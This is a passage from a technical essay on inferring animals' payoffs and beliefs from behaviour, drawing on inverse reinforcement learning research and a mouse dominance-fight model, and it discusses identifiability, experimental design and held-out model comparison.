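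Despite this ambiguity, the actions determine the expected payoff from a mutual attack and allow predictions about more encounters of the same kind, but they don't determine how the animal would act if its beliefs changed. Suppose a new opponent is certain to attack but looks so weak that both the original and the confident agent believe they would win with probability 0.9. The original agent attacks with probability 0.90 and the confident one with probability 0.73. If the opponent looks like an even match, these probabilities fall to 0.27 for the original agent and less than 0.001 for the confident one.

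### Payoffs that only matter on average

Skalse and colleagues describe a more general ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. At even odds, payoffs of 1 for winning and −3 for losing average −1, as do payoffs of −2 for winning and 0 for losing. An animal with the second set of payoffs hates winning and does not mind losing, yet it would behave like an animal with the first set as long as the odds stayed even. If the chance of winning rose to 0.9, its expected payoff from fighting would be −1.8, against 0.6 for the first animal. The convention that a victory is worth 1 excludes this example, but the observer assumes that convention and cannot infer it from the actions.

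*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is one of only two ambiguities that remain when a single agent makes softmax choices with a known temperature in a known environment. The other is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The agent's choices cannot affect the total of these bonuses and deductions over time.

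Potential shaping matters if mice look beyond the current encounter. Losing today might make tomorrow's opponent bolder, and a mouse that anticipated this would avoid defeat more than its wounds alone would justify. Because the mouse model treats each encounter separately, its penalty for defeat may combine the immediate harm with the later consequences the mouse expects, and it would be impossible to tell from the record how much each contributes.

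These two ambiguities do no harm in an unchanged environment. Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. But they also show that if the probabilities of the outcomes change even slightly, there are always some rewards that fit the old behaviour but rank policies in the new environment as differently as any two rewards can.

That is a worst case, in which every outcome in every situation may have any reward. The fight game has only two unknown costs, so an observer's errors should be less extreme. Still, the predicted behaviour of the original and confident agents towards a new opponent can differ by a factor of several hundred, even though the agents differ only in their win beliefs and costs of defeat.

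### More than one equilibrium

In a game, a player's actions depend partly on which equilibrium the players have settled into. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, where two hunters independently choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. The payoffs when the other player hunts a hare could be anything. Hunting hares together is an equilibrium in the original game, but it isn't under some of the payoffs that fit the observation.

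A settled pair of mice in which one always attacks and the other always defends is similarly uninformative. The winner's behaviour shows that it prefers an easy victory to no fight, which the payoff table already assumes. The loser's behaviour shows that it expects at least as much harm from fighting back as from defending. If its win belief is 0.2 and α is 0.5, then A is at least 0.875. Neither mouse's behaviour shows how much a defeat would hurt the winner, and a thousand more days of the same behaviour would add no information.

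Noisy choice makes the record more informative, because how often an animal departs from its usual move shows how strongly it prefers that move. Freihaut and Ramponi use quantal response equilibria for this reason. They argue that the noise also guarantees a single equilibrium, which is true of zero-sum games but not of the fight game, where an evenly matched pair can have three equilibria.

Noise is not enough to determine the payoffs. A payoff depends on both players' moves, but a player's choice frequencies cover only its own moves. The observer therefore learns how good each move is on average against the opponent's usual play, but not how good it is against each of the opponent's moves.

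Freihaut and Ramponi can recover the payoffs of a zero-sum game, up to a constant, by assuming that each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own move and a part that depends on the opponent's. This assumption would not work for the fight game, because it would give attacking the same advantage over defending whatever the opponent did. That advantage is 1 against a defender, so it would also be 1 against an attacker, and no animal would have a reason to back down.

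The choice of equilibrium also affects the estimated costs. Suppose an animal with a win belief of 0.5 attacks 32% of the time, and the observer somehow knows that α = 3 and βa = 3. The estimate of A then depends on what the observer thinks the animal expects:

- If it averages over the two pure equilibria, as in the published mouse model, q is 0.5 and A is 10.
- If it expects its opponent to attack exactly as often as it does itself, as in a symmetric quantal response equilibrium, q is 0.32 and A is about 12.8.
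- If it expects to be the defender in a settled pair, q is 1 and A is 7.5.

In all three cases, an animal with even odds that attacks less than half the time must have a cost of defeat above 1 + 2α (7 when α = 3), whatever it expects of its opponent. This inequality can be more trustworthy than any of the three estimates, because it does not require the observer to know which equilibrium the animal has in mind.

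### When the animal's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the animal tends to choose the action that is better for it. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an observer who has to infer this tendency too. They conclude that the observer cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it using behaviour alone.

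Suppose an animal attacks until it suffers a defeat and mostly defends afterwards. At least four explanations fit equally well:

- It dislikes defeat, has learned that it is weak, and usually does what is best for it.
- It enjoys defeat and dislikes victory, but usually does what is worst for it.
- It wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule to stop attacking after a defeat.
- It is perfectly rational, and what it wants is to attack before a defeat and to defend afterwards.

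The second explanation extends the scale ambiguity to negative factors. Multiplying every payoff and the choice sharpness by −1 leaves their product unchanged, so the model predicts the same behaviour. Modellers normally rule this out by requiring the choice sharpness to be positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. A full description of an animal's goals and how it pursues them already contains everything needed to produce its behaviour. Redescribing that behaviour as a bare rule, or as a goal in itself, makes the description hardly any longer and often shorter. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, a learner looking for the simplest combination of goals and decision-making will always have degenerate solutions like these available.

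A better reply is that researchers studying mice have more than the animals' actions to go on. Defeated mice can have wounds, and natural selection is unlikely to favour animals that seek them out, which makes the second explanation absurd. Experiments on what mice learn and remember provide evidence about the third. But these facts come from outside the record of actions, so anyone who uses them accepts the argument's main point. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that an observer needs some assumptions that observed behaviour cannot supply.

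Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the decision process from data instead of assuming it, in a separate step from learning the rewards, and met serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues tested many models of human irrationality in 2021 and got more encouraging results. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

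If all four explanations make the same predictions, an observer can forecast the mouse's behaviour without choosing between them. But the observer must also assume that the mouse tends to act in its own interest to draw conclusions about its welfare from the record, such as that defeat is bad for it, or ten times as bad as victory is good.

### How wrong the choice rule can be

An observer may accept that assumption but get the details wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors a softmax model can tolerate. If the inferred rewards must rank all policies correctly, the only tolerable error is a wrong temperature. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choice tolerates no error.

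The softmax model does better if the observer only wants to know which action is best in each situation. This requires only that the animal takes each action some of the time and the best one most often, whatever the exact formula for its mistakes.

In the fight game, the threshold can therefore be estimated more reliably than the costs. Suppose that real mice attack more than half the time when attacking is better and less than half the time when defending is better, but that the probability does not follow the softmax curve. With enough data, an observer could still find the true threshold, the win belief at which they attack half the time against a certain attacker. But the estimate of choice sharpness would have no clear meaning, and the costs calculated from it could be wrong.

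Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is wrong about the chances of the outcomes, or about how much the agent discounts the future, can infer payoffs that imply the wrong best action. In the fight game, the relevant chances are the animal's own beliefs about winning, which nobody can observe. If a mouse expects to win 80% of the time but the observer believes it gives itself even odds, the observer will put the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.8, however well the model fits the mouse's actions.

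## Choosing observations that separate payoffs from beliefs

New kinds of observation can remove some of these ambiguities, but more encounters of the kind already observed would not remove any. An observer can watch animals while their beliefs are still changing, control whom they meet, or, if the players are people, ask them what they believe, though each approach needs its own assumptions.

### Watching agents while they learn

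The undecided agent (A = 3, win belief 0.5) and a confident one (A = 9, win belief 0.8) attack with the same probability in their first fight. In the previous section, the confident agent thought it had a good chance even as the weaker fighter, and the two attack probabilities stayed equal after a defeat. Suppose instead that both agents think they would win a mutual attack with probability 0.9 as the stronger fighter and 0.1 as the weaker, and that the confident agent is 87.5% sure it is the stronger, which keeps its win belief at 0.8.

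Both agents now attack an opponent that is certain to attack, and both lose. With α = 0.5, βa = 2 and a learning rate of 0.8, the defeat has these effects:

| | Undecided agent (A = 3) | Confident agent (A = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the stronger | 0.5, then 0.18 | 0.875, then 0.525 |
| Win belief | 0.5, then 0.244 | 0.8, then 0.52 |
| Probability of attack | 0.27, then 0.045 | 0.27, then 0.001 |

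The two win beliefs fall by similar amounts, 0.26 and 0.28. But when the opponent is certain to attack, an agent's log-odds of attacking change by βa(1 + A) times the change in its win belief. This multiplier is 8 for the undecided agent and 20 for the confident one. An observer who knows how much an agent's win belief changed can therefore work out βa(1 + A) from the change in its behaviour.

It is difficult to know how far the defeat moved the belief. If the confident agent had a learning rate of 0.29 instead of 0.8, it too would attack with probability 0.045 after the defeat. A second defeat would separate the agents again, with attack probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005. A longer record can therefore make up for an unknown learning rate, but not for an unknown update rule. The confident agent of the previous section, which also had A = 9, attacks with the same probability as the undecided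 one after any number of defeats.

### Simulated learners

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that an agent can reveal more about its rewards while it is learning than after it has finished. In the paper's simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit the agent prefers.

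An agent that already knows these odds favours the action more likely to produce its fruit. As ε increases towards 0.5, its choice matters less and its preference between the actions weakens. At ε = 0.5 it chooses at random, and the observer learns nothing from its choice.

A learner starts with no opinion about either action, so its first choice is uninformative. If it gets an apple and then repeats the action, it probably likes apples, and if it switches, it probably prefers bananas. This inference works equally well for any ε. At ε = 0.5 neither action affects which fruit the learner gets, so it is wrong to repeat or switch because of the last fruit, but an observer who knows the learning rule can still infer its preference from that choice.

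Giles and Chan then built an environment with four possible reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, so an agent that has finished learning behaves the same way under all of them. After 500 recorded runs of this agent, the observer could not tell which reward function was correct. When the observer instead watched an agent that was still learning and chose fairly consistently, it identified the correct one with near certainty.

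The explanation seems to be that this learner values untried actions at zero, while the shaping changes the value of every action it has tried in a given situation. The shaping therefore affects whether the learner tries something new. An observer who assumed a different starting value could infer the wrong reward.

A third test measured the harm from wrong assumptions about learning. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two rewarded squares, each worth 0 to 4. This made 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. When the observer treated a learner as a fixed agent, or a fixed agent as a learner, it gave the true rewards a probability barely above 4% after 181 runs.

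Smaller errors affected the inference less. A parameter, λ, set how much the learners relied on the rewards they received rather than on their own estimates of what would follow. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the observer gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. This is encouraging for an observer who knows roughly how an animal learns. But all these learners updated the values of their actions from rewards, and mistaking such a learner for a Bayesian one would be a larger error than any in this test.

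On the grid, learners revealed more than fixed agents when choices were noisy, and less when choices were precise. In randomly generated environments, a single run of a learner revealed less than a single run of a fixed agent, but many runs of a learner revealed more in total than many runs of a fixed agent. Giles and Chan explain that a fixed agent keeps demonstrating the same near-optimal behaviour, while a learner shows how it reacts to many different experiences. A mouse that has settled into attacking or defending every day is like the fixed agent.

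### Inferring rewards from changes in behaviour

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, try to recover rewards from the changes in a learner's behaviour. They assume that the learner repeatedly adjusts its behaviour in the direction that most increases its expected reward. The observer estimates the learner's behaviour at several stages, then looks for the rewards that best explain the changes between them.

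The method also estimates the agent's learning rate at each step. This creates another scale ambiguity, because doubling the rewards and halving every learning rate produces the same steps. The method also gets no new information once the agent reaches its best policy, since the steps then shrink to zero.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that the observer knows the learning rate, which fixes the scale. They contribute a way to estimate behaviour that keeps changing. A single run contains too few actions to estimate an agent's policy, so they pool several consecutive runs and treat them as if one policy had produced them all. Pooling more runs reduces the sampling error but increases the error from mixing different policies.

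With mice, it would be better to pool animals with the same history than to pool consecutive days. For example, the observer could take all the mice that attacked and lost on day 1 and look at what they did on day 2. Each mouse provides one action per day, and a single defeat may change its behaviour, so averaging over several days would hide the change the observer needs to see.

### Changing the opponent

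A cost of defeat belongs to the animal, while its win belief and attack expectation depend partly on whom it faces. Changing the opponent can therefore change the beliefs and leave the costs alone. Extreme opponents are especially useful because they leave little doubt about what the animal believes:

| Opponent | Log-odds of attacking | With A = 3, α = 0.5, βa = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to defend | βa | 2 |
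| Certain to attack and certain to lose | βa(1 + α) | 3 |
| Certain to attack and certain to win | −βa(A − α) | −5 |

The first row gives βa, the second then gives α, and the third gives A. The observer needs to know only that the animal recognises each kind of opponent, not how it learns.

But the log-odds of attacking are hard to measure in extreme cases, because the animal does almost the same thing every time. If the log-odds are −5 against an opponent that is certain to win, the animal attacks with probability 0.007 and has about an even chance of never attacking in 100 encounters. If it never attacks, the observer can conclude only that the cost of defeat is above some minimum. Behaviour varies more against less extreme opponents, but the observer is less sure what the animal believes about them.

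In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) separate what an agent wants for itself from what it wants for others by observing it with different companions. In their model, an agent's effective reward is its own reward plus an altruism level, λ, times the average reward of the others in its group. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ gains from harming others.

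The same distinction could matter in a fight. Suppose the two-hypothesis agent is spiteful, with λ = −0.5, and its opponent also has A = 3 and α = 0.5. Beating an attacker is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 to the agent, because it enjoys the opponent's loss. Losing to an attacker is worth −3.5, and defending against one is worth −1. If the opponent is certain to attack, the agent behaves exactly like a selfish agent with A = 5 and α = 2.5.

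A second opponent that would lose 9 from a defeat instead of 3 can reveal the agent's spite. If the agent is equally confident of beating either opponent, a spiteful agent will be keener to attack the second, while a selfish agent will treat both the same because it doesn't care about their losses.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this result. For a game with n players, it requires n + 1 agents, each observed in at least two groups. The observer can then determine every altruism level exactly, and every agent's own rewards up to a constant, if and only if the groups lead to sufficiently different behaviour, for which three groups can be enough.

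They tested this on random three-player games, using the same total number of recorded runs with and without varied groups. An error of 1 corresponds to random guessing. Under their best method, the error in the altruism levels was 0.352 when a single group supplied all the data and 0.024 when four agents were arranged in all four possible groups. Another of their methods, which assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, improved only from 0.059 to 0.040, so how much varied groups help depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Variety also helps only up to a point, because with a fixed number of runs, each additional group leaves fewer runs for the others.

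The theorem does not apply directly to the mice. It assumes that agents already know each other's rewards, and Villin and Dimitrakakis note that behaviour would otherwise change as the agents learned about each other. It also assumes a single quantal response equilibrium, whereas evenly matched fighters can have three. But the requirement that groups lead to different behaviour still applies. The losing mice changed opponents daily from day 4 to day 20, but this added little information about the costs because every opponent was a practised attacker.

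### What the regrouped mice add

Regrouping winners with winners and losers with losers on days 21 and 22 varied the opponents more usefully. Shuvaev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of mice after the regrouping: winners that remained winners, winners that became losers, losers that became winners, and losers that remained losers.

Before the regrouping, a winner had faced only defenders for 17 days. If it expected them to defend, its actions reflected only its choice sharpness, as in the first row of the table of extreme opponents. Regrouping set confident mice against other attackers and gave losers a chance to meet an opponent that might back down.

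The winners that became losers are particularly informative. A mouse that loses on day 1 was probably undecided about which animal was stronger, while a mouse that loses on day 21 has a long run of victories behind it. Both have the same payoff for defeat in the model, so any difference in their reactions must come from their beliefs. In the two-hypothesis example, an undecided agent's probability of attacking an opponent that is certain to attack falls from 0.27 to 0.045 after a defeat. If the same agent were 95% sure that it was the stronger, the probability would fall only from 0.87 to 0.62. An observer who assumes the wrong payoff for defeat might match one of these reactions by adjusting the agent's initial belief, but would find it harder to match both.

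Two days is a short time for this comparison because each regrouped mouse provides only one action, on day 22, that can show what it learned from its first regrouped fight. And if winners can recognise other practised winners, their beliefs on day 21 would differ from those in the model, and the estimated costs might shift to compensate.

A more basic problem is that the payoffs may have changed by day 21. If habitual winners come to value victory more, as Smagin and colleagues' observations suggest, a mild reaction to losing that day no longer shows that a mouse was confident.

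One check would be to regroup some mice after 3 days and others after 20. A change in payoffs that takes weeks to develop should affect only the later group. Randomly choosing which mice gain experience of winning, by pairing them with much lighter opponents, would also help, because the mice that became winners in the actual experiment may have been bolder from the start.

### Letting the observer control the opponent

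An observer that can control how the opponent behaves can create the variation it needs. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a person walking through a maze to a goal that only the person knows. A computer agent decides which doors to unlock, and each choice in effect creates a new maze. Since the person's route through one maze may fit several goals, the agent can narrow them down by observing routes through several mazes.

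*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, published in October 2026 by Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, applies this to players whose interests may conflict. One player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds with a softmax choice. The leader wants to learn the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good policy for itself. The paper proves that in some games the leader cannot learn enough from any single policy, however many responses it observes.

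Their algorithm therefore changes the leader's policy as it learns:

1. Start with a planned set of varied policies and record the follower's responses.
2. Find the rewards that make all the responses so far most likely.
3. For each possible next policy, calculate how much the response should reduce the remaining uncertainty about the rewards.
4. Play the policy with the largest expected reduction, record the response and return to step 2.

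The leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses roughly halve it. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing policies can do much better in the hardest cases. The algorithm's guarantee requires an initial stage that can be extremely long if the follower responds sharply to its rewards, though the algorithm can run with a shorter stage or none. In a simulated contest between a ranger patrol and a poacher, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including choosing the patrol's policy at random each time.

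Step 3 uses Fisher information, which for a choice between attack and defence is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of attack. This is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only 0.04 when P is 0.045, so an encounter is more informative when the observer can't easily predict the action. The algorithm also favours policies that help estimate the parts of the rewards that earlier responses revealed little about.

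An experimenter who controls the opponent's policy also controls the attack expectation q, provided the animal knows that policy. To separate payoffs from beliefs, the experimenter must also change the win belief by a known amount, because varying q alone gives no way to tell the undecided and confident agents apart before their first fight.

### Asking players what they believe

If the players are people, the experimenter can ask for their beliefs before each encounter. The undecided agent would report a win belief of 0.5 and the confident one 0.8, so the observer could tell them apart before they fought. If the reports are accurate and vary enough, the observer can estimate the costs and the choice sharpness directly from the log-odds formula.

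Experimenters often use a scoring rule to pay players for accurate reports. Under the quadratic rule, a player who reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. A player who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to receive 0.84 by reporting 0.8, compared with 0.80 by reporting 1 and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. Reporting honestly gives the highest expected payment, although a player who dislikes risk may still report a probability closer to 0.5.

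Nyarko and Schotter (2002) used a scoring rule of this kind in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*. The players' stated beliefs about their opponents differed greatly from the beliefs that standard learning models calculate from the opponents' past moves. The stated beliefs also explained the players' choices better, and using them changed the estimated parameters considerably. This suggests that using the wrong beliefs in a model can make its other estimates wrong.

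Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that in a repeated game of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, beliefs inferred from the opponent's past actions could predict choices better than the beliefs players stated. Asking for beliefs with a scoring rule also changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only among players whose own payoffs were strongly asymmetric. Asking players which move they expected, without paying for accuracy, did not have this effect.

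The fight game has both features that caused trouble. Its payoffs are very unequal if a player loses several times as much in a defeat as they gain in a victory, and beliefs change most in the early rounds. An experimenter could ask only a randomly chosen half of the players about their beliefs and check whether the two halves play alike.

Even if asking does not affect play, random errors in the stated win beliefs make choices look less sensitive to belief than they are. An observer who treats the reports as exact will then underestimate βa(1 + A), and may underestimate the penalty for defeat. Mice cannot report their beliefs, so the closest substitute is to look for signs of them in the brain.

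### Choosing the next opponent or condition

These ideas can be combined into a short procedure:

1. List the explanations that fit the existing record about equally well. Include different update rules as well as different costs.
2. For each opponent or condition available, calculate the probability of attack under every explanation.
3. Work out how many encounters each condition would need to tell the explanations apart, and prefer the one that needs fewest.
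4. Check whether the answer depends on an assumption about learning. If it does, look for a condition that fixes the beliefs from outside.
5. Run the condition, refit the models and start again. Stop when all the explanations that remain give the same answer to the question of interest.

The next table applies steps 2 and 3 to the undecided and confident agents. The last two columns show how many independent fighters an observer would need, on average, for the data to favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1:

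| Condition | Undecided agent attacks (A = 3) | Confident agent attacks (A = 9) | Fighters needed if A = 3 | Fighters needed if A = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fight, opponent certain to attack | 0.27 | 0.27 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| After a victory, opponent certain to attack | 0.74 | 0.60 | 68 | 63 |
| After a defeat, opponent certain to attack | 0.045 | 0.001 | 26 | 75 |
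| After a defeat, opponent known to attack half the time | 0.37 | 0.09 | 10 | 14 |
| Players know the odds of winning are even, opponent known to attack half the time | 0.62 | 0.08 | 3 | 4 |

After a defeat, a less aggressive opponent is much more informative than one who is certain to attack, because the agents are then no longer almost sure to defend. To use the three conditions that follow a victory or defeat, the observer must know the update rule. The last condition doesn't require this, because the experimenter tells the players their chances instead of leaving them to learn from fights. It needs the fewest fighters and the fewest assumptions about learning, but it works only with players who can understand the odds and believe them.

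## Comparing static and updating models on held-out animals

A model can fit well for the wrong reasons on the animals used to tune it, so observers usually estimate its parameters from some animals and score its predictions on others. Data kept out of the fit are called held-out data, and the probability the fitted model assigns to them is the held-out likelihood.

Shuvaev and colleagues fitted each model to the 88 mice that took part for 22 days, then scored it on the mice that took part for 3, 10 or 20 days. There were 114 of these held-out mice according to the main text and 104 according to an appendix, but the group sizes add up to 114.

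### Predicting a new mouse

For a new mouse, the observer keeps the fitted parameters and runs the model forward as in the fit, predicting each action before updating the beliefs. The mouse's own past therefore changes its beliefs but not the costs, the choice sharpness or the learning rate.

Suppose an observer has learned the two-hypothesis agent's parameters from other animals. A new agent of the same kind meets an opponent that always attacks. The agent attacks and loses, then defends twice. As before, the updating model scores 1.41 nats and the model with frozen initial beliefs scores 1.94. The model with frozen final beliefs scores 3.19, much worse than either. Those beliefs already reflect the defeat, so the model predicts both defences well, but it gives the opening attack a probability of only 0.045.

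Exponentiating a difference in nats gives a likelihood ratio. For example, the updating model's lead of 0.53 nats over frozen initial beliefs corresponds to the factor of about 1.7 found earlier.

### The published results

The next table compares the 1-ToM updating model with each alternative. Positive numbers favour the updating model, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Alternative | Held-out mice, nats per mouse | Likelihood ratio per held-out mouse | Training mice, nats per mouse |
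|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen initial beliefs | 0.68 ± 0.12 | 1.97 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| Shared beliefs | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 1.92 | 0.56 ± 0.12 |
| Frozen final beliefs | 0.51 ± 0.11 | 1.67 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| 0-ToM | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 1.55 | 0.31 ± 0.06 |
| Flexible policy | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 1.34 | 0.46 ± 0.17 |
| Shuffled body weights | 0.18 ± 0.10 (not significant) | 1.20 | 0.26 ± 0.10 |
| Rescorla-Wagner | 0.14 ± 0.11 (not significant) | 1.15 | 0.13 ± 0.12 (not significant) |
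| Wider spread of body weights | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

Shuvaev and colleagues tested each difference with a t-test across mice, which compares the average difference with how much it varies between mice. They then applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among results called significant.

Both static models predicted the held-out mice clearly worse than the updating model did. The result for frozen final beliefs is more informative, because that model draws on fights that had not yet happened and still predicted worse. Mice that ended up as losers did not behave like losers at the start, so something in them changed from fight to fight.

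Neither static model allows for temperament. A bold mouse of average weight might attack every day without learning anything. An observer who sees it attack and win on day 1 would be right to expect another attack on day 2, and the updating model gets credit for such predictions. But a fixed temperament cannot explain why some mice attack at first and then settle into defence, so it is unlikely to account for all of the updating model's advantage.

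The Rescorla-Wagner model, which has no beliefs, predicted the held-out mice almost as well as the belief model, so the comparison did not show that what changes in the mice is a belief. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.36 nats per mouse, so the belief model could be slightly worse or moderately better. If the true difference is 0.14 nats per mouse, a study would need about 550 held-out mice to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

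On average across the same mice, the 1-ToM model beats 0-ToM by 0.44 nats and Rescorla-Wagner by 0.14, so Rescorla-Wagner beats 0-ToM by 0.30. A learner with no beliefs therefore predicted the mice better than one with only primary beliefs. 0-ToM may have failed because its learning rule is poor, so its failure is weak evidence that mice have secondary beliefs, meaning beliefs about what their opponents believe.

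### Why the preprint reached a different verdict

In the preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues fitted the models to 52 mice and tested them on 82 others. They reported that the belief model had a significant advantage of 0.27 ± 0.09 nats over Rescorla-Wagner on the held-out mice, and concluded that the actions were more consistent with Bayesian updating.

The published version used more mice, but it also gave the Rescorla-Wagner model better starting values. In the preprint, both action values started at zero, so the model had to give every mouse a 0.5 probability of attacking on the first day. The published version removed this restriction.

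The starting values could explain why the belief model's advantage fell from 0.27 to 0.14 nats. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of the mice attacked on the first day. A model that predicts 0.5 would score 0.69 nats for that day, while a model that predicts 0.75 would score 0.56 on average. The difference of 0.13 nats equals the drop in the advantage. Nobody has rerun the old baseline on the new data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the starting values. But the belief model's earlier advantage may have had little to do with how mice learn.

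The published version also leaves out the preprint's two tests of the costs. Fixing A at 1 worsened the score by 0.85 ± 0.11 nats per held-out mouse, and fixing α at 0 worsened it by only 0.019 ± 0.006, though both differences were significant. The estimates of both costs later rose, so repeating these tests on the larger data set would have been useful.

### Summed evidence and consistency across animals

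The α = 0 test is significant and the published Rescorla-Wagner test is not, although the second difference is seven times as large. Adding up the evidence over all the mice makes the contrast starker:

| Comparison | Mice | Total difference | Combined likelihood ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-ToM against Rescorla-Wagner (published) | 114 | 16 nats | About 8.5 million | No |
| Free α against α = 0 (preprint) | 82 | 1.6 nats | About 5 | Yes |

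The combined ratio compares the models on the assumption that a single one describes every mouse, whereas the t-test assesses whether the average advantage would probably reappear in a new sample of mice. Against Rescorla-Wagner, the standard deviation of the difference across mice is about 1.2 nats, so each model predicts many of the mice better than the other does. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the belief model is better for only about 55% of mice. Setting α to zero makes the predictions very slightly but consistently worse.

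*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) describes the same choice for studies that combine several subjects. A fixed-effect analysis assumes the effect is the same in every subject, while a random-effects analysis lets it vary. If the effect does vary, a fixed-effect analysis underestimates the variance and makes results look more certain than they are. A random-effects analysis has little downside even when the effect is constant, so it is often recommended as the default. By this standard, the t-test across mice was a sensible choice, and the figure of 8.5 million to one is not persuasive.

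Different mice may also follow different models. Random-effects Bayesian model selection allows for this by estimating what share of the population each model describes. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) extends the method by comparing whole sets of candidate models, and reports that this improved accuracy on simulated and real data. The advantage should be greatest when only a few of the candidates are in use. The paper also tests whether older and younger people have the same mix of strategies. A similar test could show whether the mice that became winners and those that became losers learn in the same way.

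Small samples are a common weakness of such comparisons. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* reports that Piray proposed a way to calculate the comparisons' statistical power and suggested that many past studies may have been underpowered. According to *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, another comment on Piray's work, there is still little agreement on how to do these calculations.

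### What to hold out

An observer can split the data by animal, by pair or by time, and each split tests something different.

A split by animal tests whether the parameters carry over to new individuals. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split prevents information from leaking between fitting and testing, since their records contain the same fights. The mouse study split its animals by how long they took part rather than at random. Any differences between the groups, such as age or season, make the test harder for every model, which strengthens the case for the models that passed.

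No held-out mouse reached the regrouping on days 21 and 22, which limits the comparison. If Shuvaev and colleagues left out days 4 to 20 here, as they did in the fit, each held-out mouse contributed only three actions, all against the same opponent.

The updating model's advantage over frozen initial beliefs was 0.68 nats in the held-out mice and 0.57 in the training mice, which had two more scored days. If both groups behaved alike on days 1 to 3, the last two days changed the advantage by about −0.11 ± 0.16 nats. Beliefs updated over twenty days would then have predicted the regrouped mice's behavior no better than their body weights did. This is a guess because the published tables do not separate the days, but anyone with the data could check it quickly.

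Splitting the data by time would test the learning rule more severely. The observer could fit the models to days 1 to 3 and predict days 21 and 22. The existing data would also allow this across animals, by fitting to the 114 mice with short records and predicting the last two days of the other 88. Rescorla-Wagner and the belief models react differently to a new opponent, so a split by time should distinguish them better than the published split.

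### Paired mice and repeated rounds

The t-test treats the 114 mice as independent, but they fought each other. When one mouse wins, its opponent loses, so a model that predicts that fight well probably scores better on both mice. If the two members of a pair always gave the same difference between the models, there would be only 57 independent observations, and the standard errors would be 1.4 times as large.

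The main results would still hold despite this. The advantage over frozen initial beliefs would become 0.68 ± 0.17, still four standard errors from zero. But the advantage over the flexible policy, 0.29 ± 0.13, would become non-significant with a within-pair correlation of only about 0.25. Averaging the two differences within each pair before the t-test would solve the problem for the first three days. After that, the losers changed opponents daily, so the dependence extends across a network of mice.

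The search for the best model raises another concern. It worked as follows:

1. Start with one model and consider changes to it one at a time, such as freezing the beliefs or shuffling the weights.
2. Compare each changed model with the original on the held-out mice.
3. If a changed model does better, make it the new starting point and repeat.
4. Stop when no single change gives a better model.

Shuvaev and colleagues report the last round. By then, the held-out mice had helped to choose the winner, so its scores on them probably overstate its performance. If eight models were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.11 nats, the model with the best score would appear about 0.16 nats better than it is. That is more than the winner's whole advantage over Rescorla-Wagner, but much less than its advantage over either static model.

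The false discovery rate correction does not remove this bias if it covers only the last round. Testing the models on a third group of mice would remove it, as long as nobody looked at that group's scores until the search ended. The search can also miss good models that differ from the current one in two ways at once. For example, the search did not include a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose starting values depended on body weight.

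### Counting parameters

Researchers often compare models on the data used to fit them, and correct for the number of parameters because extra parameters always improve such a fit. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in effect subtracts one nat from the model's log-likelihood, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations, or about 3 nats for the 440 scored actions of the training mice.

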